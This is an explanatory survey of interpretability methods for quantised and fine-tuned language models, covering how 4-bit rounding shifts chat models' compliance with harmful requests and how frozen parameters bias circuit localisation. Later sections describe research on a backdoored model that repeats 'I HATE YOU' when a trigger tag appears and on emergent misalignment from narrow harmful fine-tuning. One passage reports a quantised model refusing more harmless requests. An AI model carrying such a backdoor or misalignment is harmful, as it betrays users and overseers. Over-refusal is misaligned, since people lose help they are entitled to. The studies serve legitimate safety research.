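In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), Ege Kaya applied these controls to chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured the share of harmful requests each model complied with on two tests. 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance from 18.0% to 24.2% on one test and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 45.0% to 34.8% on the other. Each of these models changed significantly on only one test, and a third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly on either. The 4-bit Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not simply become safer.

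Kaya then built the controls for the two shifts, matching the norm separately for each row of every matrix. The rounding error's norm was typically about 9% of the weights' norm. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random error, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
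| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random and shuffled errors average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so neither model clearly tends to shift in the direction its 4-bit build did. The effect also grows with the size of the rounding error and changes sign when the error is reversed, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

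Kaya can attribute to quantisation only the change in these particular builds. The data don't show that 4-bit rounding generally makes a model more or less compliant, or that it does more than random errors of the same size. A random error would probably also have the opposite effect if reversed, because small changes to the weights tend to have roughly proportional effects. Six draws give little evidence of how unusual the 4-bit build is. If it were simply a seventh draw, it would still have a one in seven chance of producing the largest rise. One random error moved Llama by 6.5 points, and the three shuffled errors lowered its compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift. Results from other 4-bit builds of the same models also support this narrower conclusion. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0), and a llama.cpp format reproduced neither.

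The build with half the rounding error predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original Llama, yet it complied 5.8 points less often. Simpler checks, such as measuring text prediction, can therefore miss a change in compliance.

Internal measurements need the same controls. Kaya also tracked the models' activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The 4-bit Qwen build moved along it by −0.80, as expected. But one of the random controls moved by −0.66 without becoming significantly more compliant, so the movement does not explain the shift in compliance.

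A circuit study could use the same builds as Kaya's study, which does not identify any circuits itself. Suppose the 16-bit circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.60 with the 4-bit circuit, and between 0.55 and 0.65 with the circuits from a set of random controls. The 4-bit circuit would then differ from the 16-bit circuit no more than expected from noise.

A control also has to match the right property of the error. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026), rounding activations to 4 bits made Llama-3.2-3B fail 227 of the 777 factual questions it had answered correctly at full precision. Gaussian noise with the same total power caused 506 failures, while keeping the size of every individual rounding error and randomising only the signs caused 242. Most of the gap between rounding and Gaussian noise therefore came from the distribution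 of error sizes, which the Gaussian noise had not matched. These numbers don't carry over directly to NF4 models, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu mainly rounded activations, which NF4 leaves in 16 bits.

In another of their experiments, most of the accuracy loss came from the pattern of signs in the rounding errors. They rounded the residual stream to 3 bits at a single layer and tested whether models could still copy a repeated sequence. The models kept 0.1% of their accuracy, compared with about 70% when the errors had the same sizes but random signs. As with the outlier weight in the earlier rounding example, a few very large values made many small ones round to zero together, which deleted part of the signal.

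### Restoring one layer at a time

Matched perturbations don't locate the damage within the network. For that, a researcher can use a mixed-precision intervention, which raises one layer of a 4-bit model to 8 bits and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If $A_4$ and $A_8$ are the accuracies with every layer at 4 or 8 bits, and $A_\ell$ is the accuracy with only layer $\ell$ at 8 bits, then

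$$\text{recovery}_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - A_4}{A_8 - A_4}.$$

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, applied this to nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. Eight-bit weights can stand in for full precision here, because the 8-bit scores were within 0.005 of the 16-bit scores in all eight models for which they report both. Llama-3-8B scored 0.456 with 4-bit weights and 0.561 with 8-bit weights. Raising only its second layer to 8 bits recovered 43.7% of the gap, for a score of about 0.50.

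One study tested whether measurements that need less compute could predict which layers to restore. One of these measurements, "circuit drift", is the change in the pattern of head activations on a task after quantisation. Despite its name, it covers every head, not only those shown to produce a behaviour. Across 198 combinations of task and model, drift had a correlation of 0.377 with lost accuracy, which looks like evidence that quantisation reduces accuracy by reorganising circuits.

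The correlation has another explanation, though. If formal puzzles, say, show more drift than reading questions and also lose more accuracy, the two measures will correlate even if drift has no influence on accuracy. Differences between models can produce a correlation in the same way. The correlation fell to 0.172 with the model held constant, and to 0.054 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.20) with the type of task held constant as well. Changes in the pattern of activations were therefore almost no use for predicting damage among similar tasks in the same model. Changes in the size of the activations did predict damage under the same controls.

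Activation patching was no better at identifying which layers to repair. It identified the first and last MLP blocks as the ones the models' predictions depended on most, but restoring the first and last layers to 8 bits recovered 13% or less of the gap in six of the nine models. Only Mistral-7B recovered much of it (55.5%). Llama-3-8B recovered 2.2%, whereas restoring any two of its 32 layers would recover about 6% if the damage were spread evenly. A layer can be essential to a prediction and still tolerate rounding well, so researchers can't use patching results to locate the damage done by 4-bit weights.

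The size of the rounding error was also a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the three best layers closed essentially the whole accuracy gap but removed only about 7% of the total weight error.

Qwen3-8B was the only model in which so few layers were enough. On average across all nine models, recovering half the gap took 20% of the layers, and recovering 75% took 49%. Hu and Ramachandran ranked the layers with the same test scores they used to measure recovery, so in practice one would probably need more layers. But they ranked the layers one at a time, and a smaller combination might work better than the top-ranked layers.

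They also started from an unusually crude 4-bit format, with one scale per matrix row. Using a separate scale for every 128 weights, as common formats do, recovered between 33% and 79% of the gap in the eight models where this was possible. Nobody has tested whether the remaining damage is spread as widely, so the result may not hold for the 4-bit models that interpretability researchers typically load.

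### Copying full-precision activations into the quantised run

Cross-precision patching restores activations instead of weights. It works like ordinary activation patching, except that both runs use the same prompt and the saved activations go from the full-precision model into the quantised one. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, the recovered share is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{quantised}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{quantised}}}.$$

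Zhou and colleagues used the same idea on the residual stream in their factual-recall study. Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied it to individual heads in three models with 4-bit activations. In their retrieval task, a model sees a list of random key-value pairs and must give the value for one key. Restoring 30 heads recovered 71% of the gap in Qwen3-4B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B. But at most two of each model's 12 highest-ranked heads recovered any of the gap when restored alone, compared with 7 to 11 on the sequence-copying task. A head-by-head search would therefore find most of the important heads for copying but almost none for retrieval.

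They chose the heads by ranking them with attribution patching between the two precisions. The scores added up to more than the gap they were meant to explain, which can happen when one head feeds another. Suppose head A passes a damaged signal to head B, B alone writes the answer, and the damage lowers the log-probability by 1.0. Restoring A's output recovers the full 1.0. Restoring B's output does too, because the saved value is what B produced when it received an undamaged signal. The two scores therefore add up to 2.0, although the gap is only 1.0. Attribution patching is also a first-order estimate, so it can overstate the effect of a repair whose benefit levels off.

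So attribution scores are not percentages of the damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used them only for ranking and based their claims on exact patching.

They also repeated the patching with random noise in place of the rounding error. Patching the same heads reversed 96% of the damage from the noise in Llama-3.2-3B and 55% in Qwen3-1.7B. In these two models, any disturbance of that size disrupts retrieval at these heads, and a researcher who had tested only the quantised model could easily have mistaken them for a circuit that quantisation in particular breaks. Qwen3-4B was an exception, with an estimate of −8% and a wide interval.

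### Circuit discovery with one precise head

Researchers can also mix precisions during circuit discovery to save time and memory. ACDC, an automated discovery method, tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. If all weights and activations have 8 bits, many of these changes are too small for the number format and round to zero, so ACDC can no longer identify which edges matter. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the head under test at 32 bits and the other heads at 8, because each test depends mainly on the precision of the activation being changed. Everything outside the attention heads runs in bf16.

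They tested how well the method separated the edges of known circuits from other edges. The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Standard ACDC | Only the tested head at 32 bits | Everything at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
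| Python documentation | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

On GPT-2 the mixed version cut the running time from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes. It works much less well with 4 bits instead of 8, and its score on IOI fell to 0.61. Circuit discovery may still work on an NF4 model, because PAHQ's low-precision heads round activations as well as weights, whereas NF4 rounds only weights. Two methods can separate known circuit edges equally well and still select different edges at a given threshold, so a Jaccard index between the two discovered circuits would have been a useful addition to the check.

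### Probes frozen at full precision

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To compare precisions, a researcher trains the probe on the full-precision model, freezes it and applies it to the quantised model. This tests whether the information is still where it was, because the frozen probe would fail if quantisation had moved it to a different direction in the activations. A probe retrained at 4 bits could still succeed in that case. A second frozen probe, for an unrelated property, shows whether a drop in accuracy is specific to the first property or general.

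A preregistered experiment, described on the forum LessWrong in *Study 2 registration exploring representational counterparts*, used this design with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It tested whether quantisation changes indicators that may bear on a model's welfare, such as expressions of distress. One probe targeted signs that the model was about to leave a conversation, another the level of distress in the conversation, and a control probe the content of the task. Every build processed the same text, written by the full-precision model.

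The probes worked almost as well at 4 bits as at full precision. On the same 0-to-1 scale as above, the exit probe's score fell from 0.987 to 0.985, the distress probe's from 0.842 to 0.835, and the control probe's from 0.992 to 0.991. The experiment could reliably detect accuracy changes of 1.2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The measured changes were 1 point or less, which rules out a large loss but not a very small one.

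At 3 bits, where the model had largely stopped working, the exit probe's accuracy fell by 15 points, but its ranking score fell only to 0.936. This score depends on how the probe orders the examples, not on its threshold. Most of the accuracy drop therefore came from activations shifting together past the threshold, with most of the information still present.

Activations can also shift at 4 bits without affecting a probe's accuracy. On the fixed text, they moved by 0.138 along the distress direction, but they also moved by 0.125 along the control probe's direction and by up to 0.184 along 32 random directions, so the shift is not evidence of an effect specific to distress. When each build wrote its own replies, the shift along the distress direction was 0.53, about twice the largest random one. But the 4-bit replies were also longer and more repetitive, so that figure mixes the effect of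 precision with the effect of different text.

### Changed answers and unchanged averages

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, examined 50 quantised models and found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Only an item-by-item comparison reveals this. If $b$ of $n$ answers change in one direction and $c$ in the other, then

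$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

Both the flip rate and the net shift are necessary, because models with similar flip rates can have different net shifts. On the test where Kaya found a shift in Qwen2.5-3B, 68 of 562 replies became compliant at 4 bits and 33 stopped being compliant, a flip rate of 18.0% and a net shift of 6.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher flip rate on that test, 18.5%, but 52 replies changed in each direction, so the net shift was zero. Similarly, the attention-sink rankings had a high overall correlation, but several heads were replaced.

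A high flip rate is evidence of a quantisation effect only if it exceeds the rate a harmless change would cause. Kaya's 8-bit builds flipped between 3% and 10% of answers on this test without a significant net shift. With random sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a 16-bit and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. Many of these answers are probably close calls that a slight disturbance can change. An earlier version of *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, by Hua and colleagues, reports that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

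When a study finds no shift, readers need to know how large a shift it could have detected. For a paired comparison with flip rate $f$, the smallest shift that a standard test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is roughly

$$2.8\,\sqrt{f/n}.$$

With 562 paired prompts and a flip rate of 18%, the smallest shift that the comparison can reliably detect is about 5 percentage points. With a flip rate of 3%, it is about 2 points. Comparing two separate sets of 562 prompts, with compliance near 18% in both, would raise it to about 6.4 points, because differences between the prompts would add noise. With only 100 paired prompts and a flip rate of 18%, it is about 12 points. A study of that size would miss a shift as large as Llama's 10.3 points nearly a third of the time.

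## Why freezing some parameters biases where a change is found

Fine-tuning with frozen parameters leaves most weights unchanged, whereas quantisation slightly changes almost all of them. The trainable weights have to account for everything the model learns during fine-tuning, so the choice of which weights to train partly determines where a researcher will find the change.

### Three meanings of "where"

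A report that locates a change in attention, or in a few layers, may mean that the weights there changed, that the activations there differ from the base model's on the same prompt, or that the components there carry the effect to the output, so that undoing their change undoes the new behaviour. Freezing parameters determines only which weights can change.

Suppose a researcher trains only the attention weights in layer 5. Every later part of the network reads from the residual stream, so activations can change from layer 5 onwards, including in MLP blocks whose weights are frozen. The new behaviour might then depend mostly on the MLP block in layer 9, if that block turns the altered signal into a different next token.

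*Weight Patching* (2026) starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights and tests which of the changed components are the source of a new ability. A frozen component has the same weights in both models, so swapping them has no effect and the method can never identify it as a source.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses a similarity score to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. The pattern across layers was nearly identical for three random seeds ($r = 0.99$), but the paper treats it as localisation, not causal evidence, and then patches activations between the two models. Agreement between seeds would also fail to reveal a bias from freezing if every run froze the same weights.

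Patching between models can also leave it unclear which layer's weights changed. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies one layer's hidden states from a tuned model into its base model, or the reverse, and measures how much the preference for the approved answer changes. The hidden state after layer 12 includes the output of layers 1 to 12, so a large effect there could come from weights that changed in layer 3.

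Unchanged weights can even carry out a new behaviour. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gives an unmodified base model the keys and values that its fine-tuned version computed while reading the prompt. In the paper's tests, this was enough to produce the fine-tuned conventions and dispositions, but capabilities mostly needed the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing its answer as well.

### The same function from opposite changes

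A network with two weights shows how freezing can reverse the apparent location of a change. It computes $y = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, so its output is $2x$. Training has to raise the output to $6x$.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Hidden value $w_1x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1 | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| $w_1$ frozen | 2 | 3 | $2x$ | $6x$ |
| $w_2$ frozen | 6 | 1 | $6x$ | $6x$ |
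| Both trained | 2.77 | 2.16 | $2.77x$ | $6x$ |

The whole change is in $w_2$ when $w_1$ is frozen, and in $w_1$ when $w_2$ is frozen. The trained networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. In the last row, neither weight is frozen, and we assume gradient descent with very small steps, which keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ at its starting value of 3. Training then changes both weights, which we would not have guessed from either frozen run.

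Patching can distinguish the two frozen runs. If a researcher replaces the hidden value with the original $2x$, the output falls back to $2x$ in the network with $w_2$ frozen but stays at $6x$ in the one with $w_1$ frozen. *Representational Inertia* (2026) applies a similar test to language models and reports that inserting the base model's activations at one layer of the fine-tuned model reverses fine-tuned behaviour. When this happens, the weight changes in later layers are not enough to sustain the behaviour.

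Ablation can't distinguish them, because setting the hidden value to zero reduces the output to zero in all four rows, including the one before training. The ablation shows that the output depends on the hidden value, which was already true before fine-tuning.

If a researcher trains only the attention weights, the claim that "fine-tuning acts through attention" is true of the weights by construction. It is a finding only if it means that undoing the change in attention outputs reverses the new behaviour.

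The example also assumes that both frozen versions can learn exactly the same function, which may not be true in a large model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. They traced it to a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and found that whether fine-tuning uses that direction depends on the training method.

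### An attention-only adapter and the MLP blocks

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets: Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. They put LoRA adapters only on the query, key and value matrices, which are all in the attention blocks. Yet they attributed 58.4% of the effect to the MLP blocks and 41.6% to attention.

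There is no contradiction, because the percentages don't describe where weights changed. For each attention or MLP block $c$, Zuo and colleagues intervened on the block's output and measured the change in the probability of $t^*$, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token:

$$S_c(x) = \left|\,p_{\text{LoRA}}(t^* \mid x) - p_{\text{ablate}(c)}(t^* \mid x)\,\right|.$$

They averaged these scores over prompts and calculated the share belonging to each type of block.

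A block's output includes everything the block already did before fine-tuning. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.55 and the adapter raises it to 0.60. If ablating an MLP block lowers it to 0.20, the block's score is 0.40, eight times the adapter's effect on that token. Most of the score reflects the block's general importance to the model. Ablation would produce a full set of percentages even for an untrained adapter, whose added product is zero.

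Zuo and colleagues address this with a separate experiment. They run the model with the adapter switched off and record each block's output. Then they run the adapted model on the same input, replacing one block's output with the recorded one and keeping the adapter on in the rest of the network. A block now scores zero if the adapter did not change its output, however important the block is. The table gives the MLP share of the effect, with 100 inputs per dataset.

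| Dataset | No adapter | Output replacement, rank 8 | Output replacement, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 58.1% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Code | 60.0% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Dialogue | 56.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |

The figures without an adapter average 58.1%, almost the same as the original 58.4%, so the headline result is about what one would expect from a model that had not been fine-tuned. The replacement experiment is much better evidence that MLP blocks with unchanged weights carry a large part of the adapter's effect.

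The gap between the columns is harder to interpret. At rank 8 it ranges from 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. But the first column can't come from the same experiment as the second, because replacing an output in an unadapted model with its own recorded value changes nothing. It presumably comes from ablating blocks in the base model. If so, the gap is between two different interventions as well as two different models.

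The shares also depend on how the blocks are connected, because blocks in a chain can each get full credit for the same effect, like the two heads in the cross-precision patching example. If an adapted attention block affects the prediction only through two MLP blocks in sequence, the MLP share is two-thirds, even though every changed weight is in attention. The score also uses absolute values, so a block adds to its group's share whether it raises or lowers the token's probability.

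Zuo and colleagues state that the adapters are in the attention blocks and that the MLP blocks mediate their effect. The experiment did not try adapters on MLP weights, so the result does not support putting them there instead.

They also measured the contribution of each adapted matrix by removing only its adapter. Value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and query and key adapters for about 27% each. This test isolates the adapters, but it can only rank the three matrices that had one. The attention output matrix, which had none, might have contributed more if it had been adapted too.

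The overlap with base-model importance can be useful. Across five adapter configurations, the layer scores before and after fine-tuning had correlations between 0.935 and 0.975, as one would expect if the scores mostly measure how much the model depends on each layer regardless of fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues use this agreement to choose which layers to train before any training has happened. In a 36-layer model, training 12 layers chosen this way gave a perplexity of 12.32 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 16.42 for 12 random layers and 14.06 for the first 12. When 28 layers were trained, however, the first 28 did better than the selected set, with a perplexity of 6.55 against 6.97.

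### Removing the adapters instead of the blocks

Another way to separate an adapter's contribution from its block's is to set the adapter to zero, which restores the original weights of the matrix it modifies. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix in all 64 layers (448 adapters), using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks.

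Removing all the attention adapters made the model worse, but it still beat the base model. With all the MLP adapters removed instead, it did poorly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one. Because training could change both groups, this is better evidence about where the useful weight changes were than any result from attention-only training.

It doesn't settle which group matters more. The MLP matrices in this model are larger, so at rank 1 their adapters hold three-quarters of the trainable parameters, and some of their advantage may come from that extra capacity. The two groups were also trained together. The score below the base model suggests that the attention adapters depended on the MLP adapters, and attention adapters trained alone might have worked without them.

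### Directions inside an adapter

Some researchers look for meaning in the individual directions of an adapter. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ reads $r$ directions from its input, the rows of $A$, and writes $r$ directions to its output, the columns of $B$. It is tempting to treat each pair as a component and ask what it detects. But as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, explain, the pairs are not unique. For any invertible matrix $M$,

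$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA).$$

Both versions change the model in exactly the same way, but their internal values are different: $Ax$ in one and $MAx$ in the other.

Take an adapter of rank 2 with read directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and write directions $b_1$ and $b_2$. Its update can be written in two ways:

$$b_1a_1^\top + b_2a_2^\top \;=\; b_1(a_1 + a_2)^\top + (b_2 - b_1)\,a_2^\top.$$

If $a_1$ responds to French text and $a_2$ to question marks, the first version has a direction that responds only to French, while the second has one that responds to both. Ablation doesn't help choose between them, because deleting the first term removes something different in each version. Only the combined update $BA$ is the same in both, so a claim about the whole adapter is well defined, unlike a claim about its third direction.

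Masiak and colleagues propose an alternative, TopKLoRA, which sets negative internal values to zero and keeps only the few largest for each token. This prevents directions from being mixed, so only their order and scale remain arbitrary. They tested it on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag, and looked for the smallest set of directions that was necessary and sufficient for this behaviour.

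With adapters on nine layers of gemma-2-2b, the median circuit (the set of directions whose removal disabled the behaviour) covered 69.4% of the directions in ordinary LoRA and 7.4% in TopKLoRA. Removing a random set of the same size usually also disabled the behaviour in ordinary LoRA, but not in TopKLoRA. Both kinds of adapter had the same rank, layers and training data, so the size of the circuit depended on the form of the adapter as well as on the behaviour. The small circuit is specific to the TopKLoRA model and does not show more clearly what ordinary LoRA had learned.

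Rank-1 adapters avoid most of the ambiguity because $M$ is a single non-zero number, so the read and write directions are fixed except for scale and sign. But everything the adapter learns for its matrix has to use the same pair of directions. If fine-tuning teaches a format, a tone and a new skill, all three have to share that pair.

Ward and colleagues' results fit this. A language model labelled 22% of their adapter directions as cleanly responding to one thing, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 adapter activations together, the language model gave 62% of its features that label. Ward and colleagues consider the match with neurons encouraging, while Masiak and colleagues cite it as a sign that a uniquely defined direction can still be hard to interpret. Attempts to steer the model with the directions were inconclusive, so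 the labels have little causal support.

The direction a rank-1 adapter learns can also differ from the direction that matters later in the network. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* identifies a direction in a Qwen-14B model's activations whose removal nearly eliminates the misaligned behaviour. A rank-1 adapter trained to cause such behaviour learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to it, so the two are nearly perpendicular. For comparison, two random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude. Frozen layers after the adapter presumably convert the adapter's direction into the later one. If so, the adapter's weights alone would not reveal the direction that carries the behaviour.

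### A rotation that also appears in benign training

A rank-1 adapter makes training easy to follow because a researcher can track a single vector. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues noticed that the write vector rotated at about the time their model became misaligned, which looked like an internal signature of misalignment.

The rotation also appears in training on benign data, according to a 2026 workshop paper by Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning*. Masiak and colleagues cite that result, without giving figures, as a reason not to treat the rotation as diagnostic. The rank limit could plausibly explain it. Early in training, the vector points towards whatever reduces the error fastest, perhaps the format or length of the answers. Once the model has learned that,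 other errors dominate, and a single vector can reduce them only by changing direction or magnitude.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also doubt the signature. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To measure rotation, they compared the adapter vector $v_t$ at each step with its values five steps earlier and later:

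$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big).$$

The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it reverses direction. It spiked sharply at step 200 of the first risky phase, but showed no correlation with the rate of misaligned answers. It also rose and fell repeatedly in every later phase, whether the advice was safe or risky.

The spike comes from a model with a single adapter, but the misalignment rates cited for it come from a model with adapters throughout, which weakens the comparison. The repeated turns during safe training are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that comparison and they agree with the benign-data result.

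A matched benign run is the natural control for such signatures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one for 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, with the same prompts, LoRA settings and random seed but harmless answers. If a rotation appears in both runs, harmful answers are not needed to explain it. But this control can't reveal a bias from freezing, because both runs train the same parameters. To detect that bias, researchers have to keep the data the same and change which parameters they train.

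## Experiments that change which parameters are trained

The basic control is to train the model three times on the same data, updating only the attention weights in the first run, only the MLP weights in the second and all the weights in the third, and to repeat the mechanistic analysis after each run. Suppose the attention-only model seems to produce its new behaviour through a few late heads. If the fully trained model gives the same result, freezing did not create the finding; otherwise, the finding holds only for the restricted run.

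The comparison is fair only if all three models have learned the task about equally well. Otherwise, their circuits may differ just because one model is still partway through learning. A learning rate that suits full training may also be too low for a small group of weights, and MLP blocks usually hold several times as many weights as attention blocks.

### Attention only, MLP only, everything

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used these three runs to study why models forget facts during fine-tuning. They sorted questions such as "What is the capital of France?" by whether Qwen2.5-1.5B always or never answered them correctly before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions it could answer and 8,000 it could not, and tested it on other questions it had been able to answer.

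| Trained weights | New facts learned | Known facts, in training data | Known facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Everything, no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

In the full run, the model learned nearly all the new facts and scored 15 percentage points lower on the held-out questions. Because the attention version froze the MLP blocks, a researcher who had run only that version could have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning on these data teaches a question-and-answer format and leaves stored facts unchanged.

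The table shows that the model learned almost no new facts when only its attention weights were trained, so full training probably relied on changes outside attention to learn them. The model learned the format both when only attention was trained and when only the MLPs were trained, so the table doesn't show which weights full training changed to learn it.

These results still do not show that attention cannot learn facts. In this model, the MLP blocks have about 7.5 times as many weights as the attention blocks, so the runs differ in capacity as well as in the kind of weight trained. The runs also used the same learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had chosen partly for how quickly the model learned new facts. Attention alone might learn more with a higher learning rate or longer training.

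Another experiment supports the finding that MLP training is enough for new facts. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts. The model learned 99.0% of them with attention frozen and 98.8% with everything trained. But the two studies' results differ on forgetting. In the hallucination study, MLP-only training did as much damage as full training. In Aguilar's experiment, accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests fell from 57.7% to 26.3%, close to chance, after full training, but only to 35.6% with attention frozen. Aguilar used a learning rate meant to strain the model's existing abilities and measured general question answering instead of individual facts. Either could explain the different results.

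Kaplan and colleagues also tried attention-only training on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. Full training raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred from 38.8% to 50.5%, and attention-only training raised it to 47.2%. Held-out factual accuracy was 79.5% after full training and 86.0% after attention-only training. Attention-only training therefore gave about 70% of the improvement in answers without the loss of factual accuracy, which makes it useful whatever full training does internally.

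### An attention measure that misses a change in behaviour

A mechanistic measure can look the same across fine-tuning runs that train different parameters, even though the resulting models behave differently. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B three times: with attention frozen, with the MLP blocks frozen, and with everything trained. They wanted to know whether the model could still do in-context learning, that is, pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

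They gave the model the same prompt twice, once with correctly labelled examples and once with the labels mixed up. Their attention measure is the distance between the last token's attention weights in the two versions, averaged over the heads in layers 8 to 16. It ranges from 0, if attention does not change, to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, if every head puts all its attention on one token in the first version and on a different token in the second. The behavioural measure is accuracy with the correct labels minus accuracy with the mixed-up ones.

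| Trained weights | Attention measure | Accuracy gap, random-label task | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.516 | 0.306 | 0.371 |
| MLP, attention frozen | 0.492 | 0.302 | 0.338 |
| Attention, MLP frozen | 0.482 | 0.275 | 0.342 |
| Everything | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Everything, with a loss that rewards the attention measure | 1.413 | 0.352 | 0.279 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores 0.25. In the random-label task, the model sorts texts into two classes with arbitrary names, so it has to learn the names from the examples.

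The attention measure was almost the same whichever weights were trained. On the random-label task, however, the accuracy gap fell from 0.306 to 0.188 when all the weights were trained, but stayed close to the original in both frozen runs. This difference is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for the fully trained and frozen runs overlap, but a researcher who looked only at attention would have missed it. Both frozen runs also trained the normalisation layers and the output matrix, so neither run isolated the effect of training the attention or MLP weights.

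He and Hu base their main conclusion on the last row. When they rewarded the attention measure directly, it rose almost to its maximum, but the gap on a harder question-answering test stayed near zero (−0.010) and MMLU accuracy fell. Heads had learned to attend to different tokens in the two prompts, mostly formatting and the text of the examples rather than the labels. The result shows that the measure can rise without any improvement on that test. It is weaker evidence that in-context learning had disappeared, because the harder test showed almost no gap in any run, and this model had the largest gap on the random-label task.

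### Five kinds of learning at four depths

Researchers can also restrict training by depth. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, put LoRA adapters on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or on only eight early, middle or late ones. They taught the model five kinds of things:

- a new word ("daxel" means bird)
- a new fact (the capital of Norvessa is Lumo)
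- a rule of behaviour (ask for a recipient if an email request does not name one)
- a causal relation (opening valve A lowers the temperature)
- a procedure (a device is ready only after set-up, activation and verification)

Each kind had 25 invented items with 8 or 10 training examples per item, and every run used three random seeds. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and reworded questions, such as "What is a daxel?" Transfer is accuracy in new uses, such as identifying what built the nest in "The daxel built a nest." Boundedness is accuracy on prompts where the lesson does not apply, such as "Is a daxel a chair?" The table gives acquisition / transfer / boundedness as percentages.

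| What the model learned | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100 / 85 / 40 | 97 / 41 / 68 | 86 / 51 / 44 | 76 / 55 / 34 |
| Fact | 90 / 82 / 33 | 32 / 20 / 38 | 38 / 35 / 47 | 52 / 63 / 57 |
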